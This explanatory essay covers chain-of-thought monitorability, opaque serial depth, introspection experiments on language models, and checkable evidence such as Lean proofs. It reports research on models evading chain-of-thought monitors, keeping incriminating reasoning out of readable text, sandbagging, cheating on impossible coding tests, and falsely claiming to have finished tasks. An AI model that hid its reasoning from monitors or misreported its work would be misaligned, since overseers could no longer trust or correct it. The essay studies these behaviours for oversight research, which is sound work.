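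The most encouraging result comes from Jia and colleagues, who used CoT Gradient to train a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics without any hints. When they later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as one with ordinary training. However, explicit mentions of the hints became rarer over the course of ordinary training and remained stable with CoT Gradient. This suggests that the method taught the model something more general than how to talk about one kind of hint. The largest model in any of these experiments had 12 billion weights, and the two methods that block attention to the prompt were too computationally demanding for the 7-billion-weight model. All the methods also aim to make the answer depend on the chain of thought. None rewards a model for revealing why it wrote an argument for rejecting the loan instead of one for granting it.

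## When reasoning has to pass through the text

Jia and colleagues had to train their models to base answers on the chain of thought. A transformer has to do this even without such training when a problem takes more steps than one pass through its layers allows. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to argue that reading the chain of thought can help people oversee AI systems.

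During a pass, information moves up from one layer to the next and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. At the thousandth token, the fifth layer can draw on all the earlier tokens, but only on what the first four layers computed for them. A longer text therefore doesn't by itself allow a longer unbroken series of steps. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes, which becomes input for the next pass.

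### A parcel that changes hands

Suppose a prompt lists fifty people and, for each, the person they would hand a parcel to. Ann would give it to Raj, Raj to Mia, and so on. Ann has the parcel now, and the question is who will have it after forty handovers.

A small hypothetical model has four layers, each of which can look up one handover. The first layer gets from Ann to Raj, the second to Mia, the third to Tom and the fourth to Lee. If the model has to answer at this point, it can only guess, because it has no layers left. If it can write "Lee" first, the next pass starts from Lee and covers four more handovers. The model needs ten passes in all and writes nine names before the answer.

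A model with a cleverer method could do better, because a transformer works on all its tokens at once. If the list is in a convenient order, the first layer can work out who would have the parcel two handovers after each person. The second layer can combine these results to do the same for four handovers, and the third for eight. Four layers could then cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 handovers. Forty is still too many, so this model would have to write at least two names.

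The argument therefore applies to steps that have to happen one after another, and a problem may have fewer of these than it seems. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that some problems, including a standard form of planning, have no shortcut around these steps if widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. A model with few layers should struggle to do much of such planning before it writes anything.

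### What the text has to contain

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand it. The first claim follows from the transformer's architecture, but the second depends on training. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they tend to use words as people do. The architecture would also allow a model to write "blue" to mean that Lee has the parcel, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use tokens with meanings nobody can decode.

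The text need not be complete either. In the ten-pass version, the model writes who has the parcel after every fourth handover and leaves out the other thirty handovers. It can also leave out any other reasoning that fits into one pass. Korbak and colleagues warn that, even on a hard task, a chain could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay in the activations.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite *State over Tokens*, a 2025 paper by Levy and colleagues, for the related idea that a readable point in a computation is a snapshot of part of its state, not an account of the algorithm. The name "Lee" is like a saved chess position. Anyone can continue from it, but it doesn't show the moves that led there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a chain of thought is often more than a snapshot, because models imitate written human reasoning, which usually spells out its steps.

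An incomplete record can be enough for a particular purpose. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain of thought is not fully faithful, but a reader who knows the missing fact can follow it. Similarly, someone with the list of handovers can fill in the thirty missing names.

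There is some evidence that models have trouble hiding reasoning they need to write down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues studied tasks on which a model performed well only with a chain of thought. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the study, it tested whether the model could do the task well while evading a monitor, usually another language model that reads the chain and looks for a particular behaviour. The models struggled to do both. This supports the claim that people can understand the chains of current models, but doesn't guarantee it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who fine-tuned a model to evade monitors would eventually succeed.

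### Measuring what a monitor can infer

Guan, Wang and colleagues developed a broader set of tests at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The set includes 13 evaluations of three kinds, in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

Intervention tests extend the hint tests of the previous section. Researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own guess to a medical case, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. The monitor only has to flag the minimum share of answers that the change must have caused.

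Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one, the model has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels and its average lifetime. Experts listed three ways to solve the problem, all of which use relativity. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find that method in the chain of thought.

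In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something about the model's behaviour that the researchers can check independently. In one, the model gets a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If its program passes the task's tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of real cases it flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone).

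A monitor that flags 80 of 100 dishonest programs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Unlike some common measures, the score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another, so it allows comparisons between models. (For process tests the second rate is set to 1, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to use a valid method.)

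Guan and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in comparisons with others.

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, although a longer chain also gives the monitor more to read. Asking the model a follow-up question about its behaviour helped too, especially when the monitor could read the new chain of thought as well as the reply.

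The effect of reinforcement learning was less clear. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two large training runs, for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose at first and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex run. The changes largely followed the length of the chains of thought. They concluded that reinforcement learning at this scale does not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but acknowledged that they had only two runs.

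In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, the monitor's score appeared to drop late in training because of a measurement error. Guan and colleagues looked at the samples and found that the model was often simply getting questions wrong, and chance variation made this look like sandbagging. They now use some of the answers to each question to decide whether the intervention had an effect, and score the monitor on the rest. With this correction, too few questions remain late in training to report a score.

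To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. A large model that reasons briefly can often be replaced by a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is much easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but it needs more computing power to run, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. This is what we would expect if larger models do more of their reasoning within each pass, but OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

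### Tasks that fit into one pass

The argument that models must write down their reasoning doesn't cover easy tasks. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas", and many harmful acts may need no more reasoning than that. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, the model lacked a tool or some information it needed and sometimes falsely claimed to have finished the work, and the monitor missed some of these cases. The researchers note that lying about a task probably doesn't require a chain of thought.

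Monitorability was also very low when models judged personal anecdotes and could please the user by agreeing. On similar stories, Du and colleagues found that a suggestion in the prompt usually determined the verdict before the model wrote anything. A monitor therefore can't rely on the chain of thought to reveal an influence that can affect the verdict without passing through the text.

More tasks may fit into one pass as models improve. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) cites studies in which frontier models increasingly answered multi-step factual questions in a single pass and completed longer tasks without a chain of thought. Meaningless filler tokens also improved some models' performance in mathematics. Filler can't add sequential steps, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel.

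### Opaque serial depth

How much a model can do without writing anything readable depends on its design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose measuring this by opaque serial depth. They treat everything a model does in response to a prompt, over all its passes, as one large circuit of simple operations. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through that circuit that avoids every point people can interpret, such as the tokens. If several circuits of reasonable size compute the same thing, the measure is based on the shallowest, which allows for shortcuts like the one in the parcel example.

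A network with one input, two layers of four neurons each, and one output has a depth of 9, counting operations that must happen one after another. The first layer contributes two, because each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero. The second layer contributes four, because each neuron also has to add up four numbers, which takes two more operations if it adds two pairs at once and then adds the results. The output contributes three, for one multiplication and the same two additions.

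For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the same method gives

depth ≤ 4370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8. At the maximum length the bound is 4,490, compared with 11,662 for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 times as many weights. These are upper bounds, because nobody can search through every possible circuit for the shallowest one.

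Changes in architecture can have a much larger effect than changes in size. Some researchers have built models that feed their final activations directly into the next pass instead of writing a token. If nobody can interpret these activations, a thousand such passes form one unbroken computation about a thousand times as deep as a single pass. If a model can store activations in a permanent memory, read them back and process them further, the depth has no fixed limit.

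Developers have a reason to try such designs, since a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the thousands of numbers in the activations behind it. But Engels and colleagues also note that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to reason in ordinary language, and that changing this tendency would probably take a lot of further training.

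A looped transformer is a smaller change. It runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token, so ten layers run three times are as deep as thirty ordinary ones. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth does not grow with the length of the response, unlike when activations replace the tokens.

All these figures depend on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Roughly, they count tokens as interpretable if the model learned them from human-understandable material such as text, code or images, and if the developer has not later added other kinds of output or made the tokens stand for a different kind of data. By this rule, the depth of open-weight models has mostly followed their number of layers and has grown slowly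 in recent years. The researchers deliberately leave ordinary reinforcement learning out of the rule, even when such training makes the text illegible. The measure therefore shows how much reasoning could stay hidden between tokens, but not whether anyone can read the tokens.

### A model that revises a whole block of text

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows why the definition of "interpretable" matters. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing from left to right. From one round to the next, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a probability-weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent the possible tokens.

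If nobody can interpret these averages, all 48 rounds count as one opaque computation. Engels and colleagues calculated that its depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the typical figure is about a third of that. If people can interpret the averages, the ratio is 1.1.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent in each average and made the rest uninformative. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests, so it did not need the discarded information for them. The researchers then examined the remaining tokens on 800 user prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85 per cent matched or resembled a token in the final text at the same position or within ten places of it. This standard is lenient, because "resembled"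 covered the 50 nearest tokens in the vocabulary, but the averages still seem to consist mostly of guesses at the final text.

DiffusionGemma was also about as monitorable as Gemma 4 on the tests by Guan and colleagues. However, its responses spanned many blocks, and reasoning passes from one block to the next as ordinary text.

Within a block, the final text can leave out a step that the model needed. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a series of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". Only someone with a record of every round could see the 3.

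A record of every round would not fully explain the process either. Any token in DiffusionGemma can influence any other from one round to the next, so it is harder to tell which led to which than in an ordinary chain of thought, where a token can depend only on earlier ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that their favourable result depends on this model's design and training, and that later models of the same kind could be more opaque.

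### GPT-6 Astra

The debate about hidden reasoning became more urgent with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*) reported that part of the model uses looped layers. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote a statement by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from a model that reasons in activations for a whole response. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

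OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it adds that its findings on evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

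The looped layers may not be the cause of the lower monitorability. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do. A model that computes more per token may need to write less, whether the extra computation comes from loops or from a larger model. Shorter chains probably don't fully explain the drop either, because the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* describes lower monitorability for most output lengths.

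OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. It is unclear how much this ability contributes to the decline. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models follow instructions about their chains of thought with their scores on six of Guan and colleagues' evaluations. The relationship varied with the instruction and the evaluation. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a model's opaque serial depth could stay the same while its chain of thought became less informative.

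## Can a model report on its own internal states?

When a chain of thought leaves out what produced an answer, a user can ask the model, but the reply can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, reported carrying the 1 when it had added by another method. Even a correct reply may not depend on the internal state it describes.

### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets several conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must also run inside the model, because any reader could infer the state from the model's earlier text. A model that describes itself as a transformer meets only the first condition, because it learned the description in training and would repeat it whatever its activations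 were.

A model's report of its temperature is a less obvious case. Temperature is a setting of the program that picks each token from the model's probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, halving the temperature changes these to 0.88 and 0.12, and doubling it changes them to 0.62 and 0.38. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a study in which models' reports of their own temperature followed the style of the text and not the actual setting. If so, a model that is asked for a wild sentence and writes one about singing teapots would say that its temperature is high, even when it is low. When the answer was correct, the model would still have based it on a sentence that anyone could read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted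 that of other models. This is unsurprising, because the program applies the temperature after the last layer has finished.

Lindsey also requires that a model represent something about its own state before reporting it, which excludes answers the model merely blurts out. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and "love" follows. The report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model may not have represented anything about its own state before it said the word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

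### Predicting oneself

Nisbett and Wilson accepted a report as evidence of inner access only if it was more accurate than an informed outsider's. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar test to language models. A typical question asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model writes "Fuji" when actually given this prompt, the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without a chain of thought.

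Without training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama was right about itself 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent and Llama 36.6, so the gap doesn't come from one model being better at the task. The gap also remained with more examples, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

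Binder and colleagues suspect that the model starts to compute its answer and then extracts the second character of that answer. This would explain why the trained models failed on questions about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since one pass through the layers can't produce a story. It would also be a narrow kind of introspection, because it covers what the model would write but not why.

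Llama had no advantage here over GPT-4o in predicting whether pressure from the user, such as "Are you sure?", would change Llama's answer. Llama's predictions were 74.5 per cent accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5 per cent accurate.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for the gap in the successful tests. Llama and GPT-4o differ in design and training data, so each may be hard for the other to predict for reasons unrelated to introspection. A fairer test would use a near-copy of the model as the outside predictor.

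Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model's own preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P(S₁) and P(S₂) are the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The researchers also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model consults its own probabilities when it replies, its replies should match them better than they match a near-copy's.

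The correlation between the models' replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. The result was the same when models chose which of two words should continue a text, even if the text was nonsense and had no right continuation for the models to agree on.

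These models had no training in self-prediction, unlike those in the earlier study, so the two results are compatible. The questions were also about English, not about the model, so it is proper for a model to answer them from what it has learned about grammar. The experiment shows that the replies don't draw on the model's own probabilities in any special way, but a model might still be able to report those probabilities if asked or trained to do so.

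### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's own experiments, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, compare the report with a state that the researcher has put there. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before a model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the pattern to a layer changes its activations from h to

h + αv,

where v is the pattern and α sets its strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts in this way, and asked whether the model noticed one and what it was about.

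A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, said that it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept, and noticed the thought before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases where the model infers the injection from what it has already written, for example after it starts talking about bread. The yes-or-no question also makes it less likely that the model was only following an impulse to say the injected word, because an impulse to say "bread" would not by itself lead it to answer "yes".

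Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings, which included injecting at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one, so a "yes" was good evidence of an injection. But if half of all trials contained an injection and every failure was a denial, a "no" would lower the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent.

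Lindsey checked whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to answer "yes", but injecting them during unrelated questions to which the answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed to notice a thought as an excuse to mention it, so he tried a prompt that let it talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

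In one failed trial, injecting "ocean" influenced the model's text without producing a correct report. The model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was too strong, the model lost track of the question, and it responded to "vegetables" by saying that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even in successful trials, the experiment supports only the model's claims that it detected a concept and which concept it was. The model may have been confabulating when it added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly.

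In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injected thoughts to the model. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into its reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the earlier activations. The people who defended a face they had rejected seem not to have checked their earlier states in this way. However, the check can be fooled, because the model claimed an intention that the researcher had supplied.

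### Noticing that something is wrong

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models can detect an injection, but researchers disagree about what this means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the experiment on large open models and found that the models often noticed an anomaly but could not identify it, and instead guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Lindsey had also seen "apple" among the thoughts that one version of Claude Opus 4 claimed to notice when nothing had been injected.

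Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether a model needs any representation of its own state to detect an injection. An injection disturbs the computation, and a model might respond to the irregularity without distinguishing a disturbance in itself from something odd in the text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports evidence for this view from a study in which models that passed the detection test could not reliably tell changes to their activations from matched changes to their input. That would undermine the inference that a model has recognised something about itself when it reports an injection. Naming the injected concept correctly is better evidence, but that result replicates less well.

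Some models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* found that injections shifted the probabilities of a model's possible answers even when the model denied the injections in the answers it gave. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when a model was acting as the assistant it had been trained to be. They conclude that the ability is largely brought out by the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant.

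Targeted training can raise the rates much further. According to Macar and colleagues, Rivera and Africa trained a model that detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may install a mechanism for this one task instead of revealing a general ability. An installed mechanism could be just as good for getting reliable reports, provided that it also works on states that nobody injected.

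### Reporting the weights behind a choice

The weights behind an ordinary preference are closer to what users want to know. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini new preferences by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary customers. One was Macbeth, who was looking for a flat. Each customer weighed five attributes, with random weights between −100 and 100, and chose the option with the higher total

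w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where each a is an attribute's value on a common scale and each w is its weight. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 80 and ceiling height −40, and two flats differ only in these. A flat that scores 0.9 and 0.5 gets 72 − 20 = 52. One that scores 0.6 and 0.1 gets 48 − 4 = 44, so he takes the first.

The training data included 50 choices per customer but not the weights. After training, the models' choices closely followed the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models were using. For versions without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. Because the models never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation,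 they could not have inferred the weights from their own choices.

The researchers then trained the models to report correctly on half the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. They also rose for customers whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. In these cases, however, a report could be accurate without introspection. If a model has a general idea of what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal, that idea can guide both its choice and its report.

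Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training the models on the choices may also have taught them to describe those preferences, without connecting the description to the process of choosing. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found this kind of side effect after training Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to certain prompts with randomly assigned words. When asked, the model could say what its first word would be, although it had never trained on such questions. A model may therefore store Macbeth's preferences twice, once for choosing and once for describing, much as the pupil stored 7 × 8 and 7 × 16 as separate facts.

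### Training a model to explain its own computation

Researchers can also use the methods for studying activations to supply the right answers for training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three kinds of question:

- what a given feature responds to;
- how the output would change if part of the activations came from a different prompt, for instance if something from "Rome is the capital of" replaced its counterpart in "Paris is the capital of";
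- whether and how the answer would change without a hint in the prompt.

In each case, the researchers first found the answer by experiment and then trained the model to state it.

After training, Qwen3-8B answered questions about how hints affected it exactly right 83.4 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, with the same training, was right about Qwen 58.1 per cent of the time. Before training, Qwen scored 8.9 per cent and said that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, when it actually would in about half. So a model whose explanations leave out the effect of hints can learn to report it. On questions about changes to Qwen's activations, Qwen scored 64.0 per cent and Llama 54.1 per cent. It is unclear why being the same model helped with hints here but not with the follow-up pressure that Binder and colleagues tested.

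The results for features suggest that a closely related model can have the same advantage as the model itself. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, against 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. But Llama 3 8B, its predecessor, scored 77.0 on the same features. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the explaining model's activations are to the target's. Song and colleagues made the same point about outsiders. A close relative can interpret the activations because it encodes information in nearly the same way, which is different from a model observing its own state.

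The explanations describe a fixed model. The explaining model starts as a copy of that model but changes as it learns, so strictly speaking, it describes its own state before the training. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise checking the explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Rewarding consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose making agreement between a model's outputs a general aim of training. They argue that ordinary training scores each output separately and therefore misses faults that appear only in comparison. An answer that flatters the user may look reasonable until someone asks the same question as a user with the opposite opinion. One version of their proposal is to maximise

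ordinary objective + λ × average of φ,

where φ is 0 if a set of outputs is consistent and −1 if it is not, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

Accurate self-description is then a special case. Suppose a model reports that it would have given the same answer without the professor's hint. The training program removes the hint and runs the model again. If the answer changes, φ is −1. The model can avoid the penalty by reporting the hint's influence or by no longer following the hint. Pres and colleagues want to use the first change to improve descriptions and the second to improve behaviour, but anyone who wants an accurate report about an existing model has to make sure that training changes the description rather than the behaviour.

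A model could also avoid contradictions by saying as little as possible. Pres and colleagues raise this problem and suggest keeping an ordinary reward for helpful, specific answers. They respond to the objection that someone still has to define consistency for every case by arguing that judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing consistent answers. They also cite a study in which consistency training made models built for the experiment more sycophantic.

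Statements can be consistent with each other and still be false, as were the pupil's beliefs that 7 × 8 = 54 and 7 × 16 = 108. The proposal is more promising for self-reports, because a program can check them against the model's own behaviour. But it rewards accurate reports whether or not they depend on the states they describe.

### Access or a good theory

A model could earn this reward by learning a theory of itself, such as "I follow a professor's hint on hard chemistry questions but not on easy arithmetic". An outsider could learn the same theory from the same examples. Changing the model distinguishes such a theory from a report based on the model's current state, because the report should change too, while the theory still describes the model it was learned from.

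Binder and colleagues tried an early version of this test. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers. The second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations. Training a model to explain its original behaviour changed that behaviour as a side effect, and the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than the original behaviour they were supposed to describe. The new behaviour was not simply easier to explain, because a second model trained to explain it scored 78.5 per cent, the same as the first model had scored on the original behaviour and lower than the first model scored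 on its own new behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first model was explaining itself with a fixed theory learned from the training examples.

This still doesn't prove that the reports depend on the states they describe. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses Morris and Plunkett's worry that a model might have a parallel structure that matches the state without being caused by it. Further training changes many weights at once, so it could change the behaviour and the parallel structure together. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) therefore uses simple internal signals, so that researchers can check what the report depends on. The paper leaves open whether models without interventional training have any special access to themselves.

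A stricter test would combine an injection with an ordinary preference. Researchers would find the activations that make floor area count in Macbeth's choices, weaken them for a single reply, and ask the model how much floor area matters. The text and weights would stay the same, so neither an outsider nor a model relying on a stored description of itself could predict the change. If the report shifted along with the choices, it would depend on the same state as they do. If only the choices shifted, the report would have come from a stored description, which might usually be accurate but would miss the researchers' change.

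## Justifying an answer without revealing how it was reached

A model that misreports why it chose a flat for Macbeth may still be right that the flat has the most floor area for the money. Anyone thinking of renting it can check this by measuring the rooms and comparing rents, without knowing anything about the model. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrived at an idea from the grounds for accepting it, which Hans Reichenbach in 1938 termed the context of discovery and the context of justification.

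A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream may have caused his belief, but the evidence for it came from the laboratory. For instance, replacing any one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with chlorine gives the same compound, as it should if the six carbon atoms form a ring of equivalent positions.

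Kekulé's story could be completely faithful and still give nobody a reason to believe in the ring. Similarly, if the loan model's output correctly showed that it rejected an applicant because of her postcode, that would expose its reasoning, but her postcode would still be a bad reason to reject her.

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, want to build AI systems around this distinction. A system would return each answer with evidence that someone can check without trusting the model, and checking the evidence should be much easier than producing it. In their mathematical example, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model wrote a program to try every possible divisor and answered yes. A sceptical user would still have to trust the program, so the model then produced a Pratt certificate, a short list of numbers from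 which anyone can confirm that a number is prime.

For the number 7, the certificate consists of the factorisation 7 − 1 = 2 × 3 and the number 3. The reader divides three powers of 3 by 7 and looks at the remainders:

3⁶ = 729 leaves 1,
3³ = 27 leaves 6,
3² = 9 leaves 2.

The exponents 3 and 2 come from dividing 6 by each of its prime factors. Because 3⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, and 3³ and 3² do not, the powers of 3 run through six different remainders before they repeat, which can happen only if 7 is prime. For the larger number, the factorisation is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and the base is 46,305,020. A reader can check that this base works without knowing how the model found it.

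### How a program checks a proof

The certificate still relies on a theorem about remainders, which the user might also doubt. The model therefore finished by writing out the theorem and the certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A much smaller proof in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
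    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement. It introduces four natural numbers, assumes that a is twice m and b is twice n, and claims that a + b is twice m + n. In words, the sum of two even numbers is even. The last line is the proof. It tells Lean to rewrite the claim using the two assumptions, which have the names ha and hb, and then the rule for multiplying out brackets:

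a + b = 2(m + n)
2m + b = 2(m + n)
2m + 2n = 2(m + n)
2m + 2n = 2m + 2n

Both sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the last line left out hb, Lean would stop at 2m + b = 2m + 2n and report an error. Lean turns the instructions into a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the instructions or how many failed attempts came first.

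The user still has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. An author can also write "sorry" to make Lean accept a gap in the proof, or add an axiom that assumes what needs proving, but other people can search for both. It is harder to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and someone who forgets this may prove a theorem about the wrong quantity. If the statement above also assumed that m is less than m, which no number satisfies, Lean would accept a valid proof that a + b = 17, because anything follows from a contradiction. Only a person who reads the statement can notice the mistake, and a statement about fluids or prime numbers may depend on dozens of definitions.

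### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI applied formal checking on a large scale in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts a day later. One had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof.

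The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

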